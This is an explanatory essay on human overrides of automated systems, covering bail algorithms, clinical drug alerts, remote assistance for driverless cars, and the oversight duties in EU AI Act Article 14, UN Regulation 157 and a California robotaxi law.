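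In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed new statistical methods.

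In medicine, clinicians often dismiss warnings from prescribing software, such as those about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. The rate alone does not show whether they were right to do so. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care and found that clinicians overrode 53 percent of them. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate, but the share was 92 percent for allergy warnings and 12 percent for warnings related to kidney function. If most allergy warnings are unnecessary, dismissing them is reasonable, but the habit may carry over to warnings that matter. Removing the useless alerts would probably do more good than making all alerts harder to dismiss.

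People also consider how an override will look. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports an experiment in which 450 remote workers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations. They adopted fewer recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, and their work got worse. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* describes a study in which workers were often penalised for disregarding AI recommendations, even when their own decisions led to better results. An employee may therefore override a machine to look competent or follow it to avoid blame, whatever the evidence.

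All these studies concern routine decisions, where the machine is usually about right and a person might improve on it slightly. They offer little evidence about stopping a machine that has gone badly wrong. Suppose staff make 10,000 routine overrides a year and lose $10 on each, a total of $100,000. The override is still worth keeping if it also prevents one $200,000 failure. A company can avoid much of the routine loss by screening small changes, as Zalando did in its experiments, while leaving the emergency stop unscreened.

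### Remote assistance

With a normal override, a person watches the machine and decides when to step in, but with remote assistance the machine requests help. A driverless car that is uncertain stops or slows down and sends a question to a person elsewhere, who looks at its camera images and answers. The car then uses the answer to continue driving itself. One assistant can serve many cars because most need no help at any given moment.

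This arrangement gives a person time to decide when the car can wait safely, but the car must first recognise that it is uncertain. Suppose a company's cars meet 1,000 difficult situations. They are confident in 950 of these and wrong in 10 of those 950. They request help with the other 50. Proceeding would be unsafe in 25 of the 50, and assistants wrongly approve one of the 25. Better assistants could prevent only that one of the 11 errors, because the other 10 never reached a person.

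The assistant also has a limited view. Cameras may not show what a driver would see by leaning forward, and the images may arrive late. An answer that was correct for the moment the assistant saw can be wrong by the time the car moves. Assistants who handle many easy questions may come to expect the usual answer.

A wrong answer is most dangerous when it releases a machine that was right to wait. In January 2026, one mistaken "No" sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus. In a safer design, one person's answer could keep the car stopped, but the car would need a second opinion or confirming sensor data before moving. It should also keep checking after it receives permission, and the permission should expire after a few seconds.

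### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to provide an override. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table compares the article with the four conditions for a working override.

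| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the default is failing | People can monitor the system, detect anomalies and stay aware of the risk of over-reliance | How often they must actually notice a failure |
| Having time | Nothing specific | How long a person has before the output takes effect |
| Having a control that works | People can disregard, override or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | How the control must perform when the system is acting against it |
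| Making the correction last | The stop brings the system to a halt in a safe state | Whether a reversed output may return |

The article deals better with the means of overriding a system than with the time people need to use them. A recruiter who has to review 300 automated rejections in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. The recruiter can reverse any of them but will probably reverse few. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not effective, since the article requires measures that suit the risks and the context. However, the article sets no numerical threshold that would settle the argument.

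Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This helps only if people with that authority are not punished for reasonable overrides. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a check that a remote assistant's answer often lacks.

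None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the amendment to 24 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's notice *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

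Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. The EU and several other countries use UN Regulation No. 157 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. This regulation is more specific about timing than Article 14. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin stopping, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request starts. In the log-normal example, about one driver in 120 would still not have responded by then, and the automatic stop protects that driver. But the system makes the request only if it detects that it has reached a limit, so the rule gives less protection against failures the system does not detect.

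The same regulation lets a driver overpower the system by steering, with a threshold to prevent accidental overrides. However, the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This is sensible if the system is right about the danger, but a mistake would recreate the conflict at Nagoya.

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so an override must come from outside. A California law whose main duties began in July 2026 requires companies to provide a voice link between emergency workers near a car and a remote human operator. Companies must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message. Two minutes is reasonable for keeping cars away from a fire, but a police officer who sees a car moving towards a pedestrian needs it to stop within a second or two, and still depends on the car to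 recognise a hand signal.
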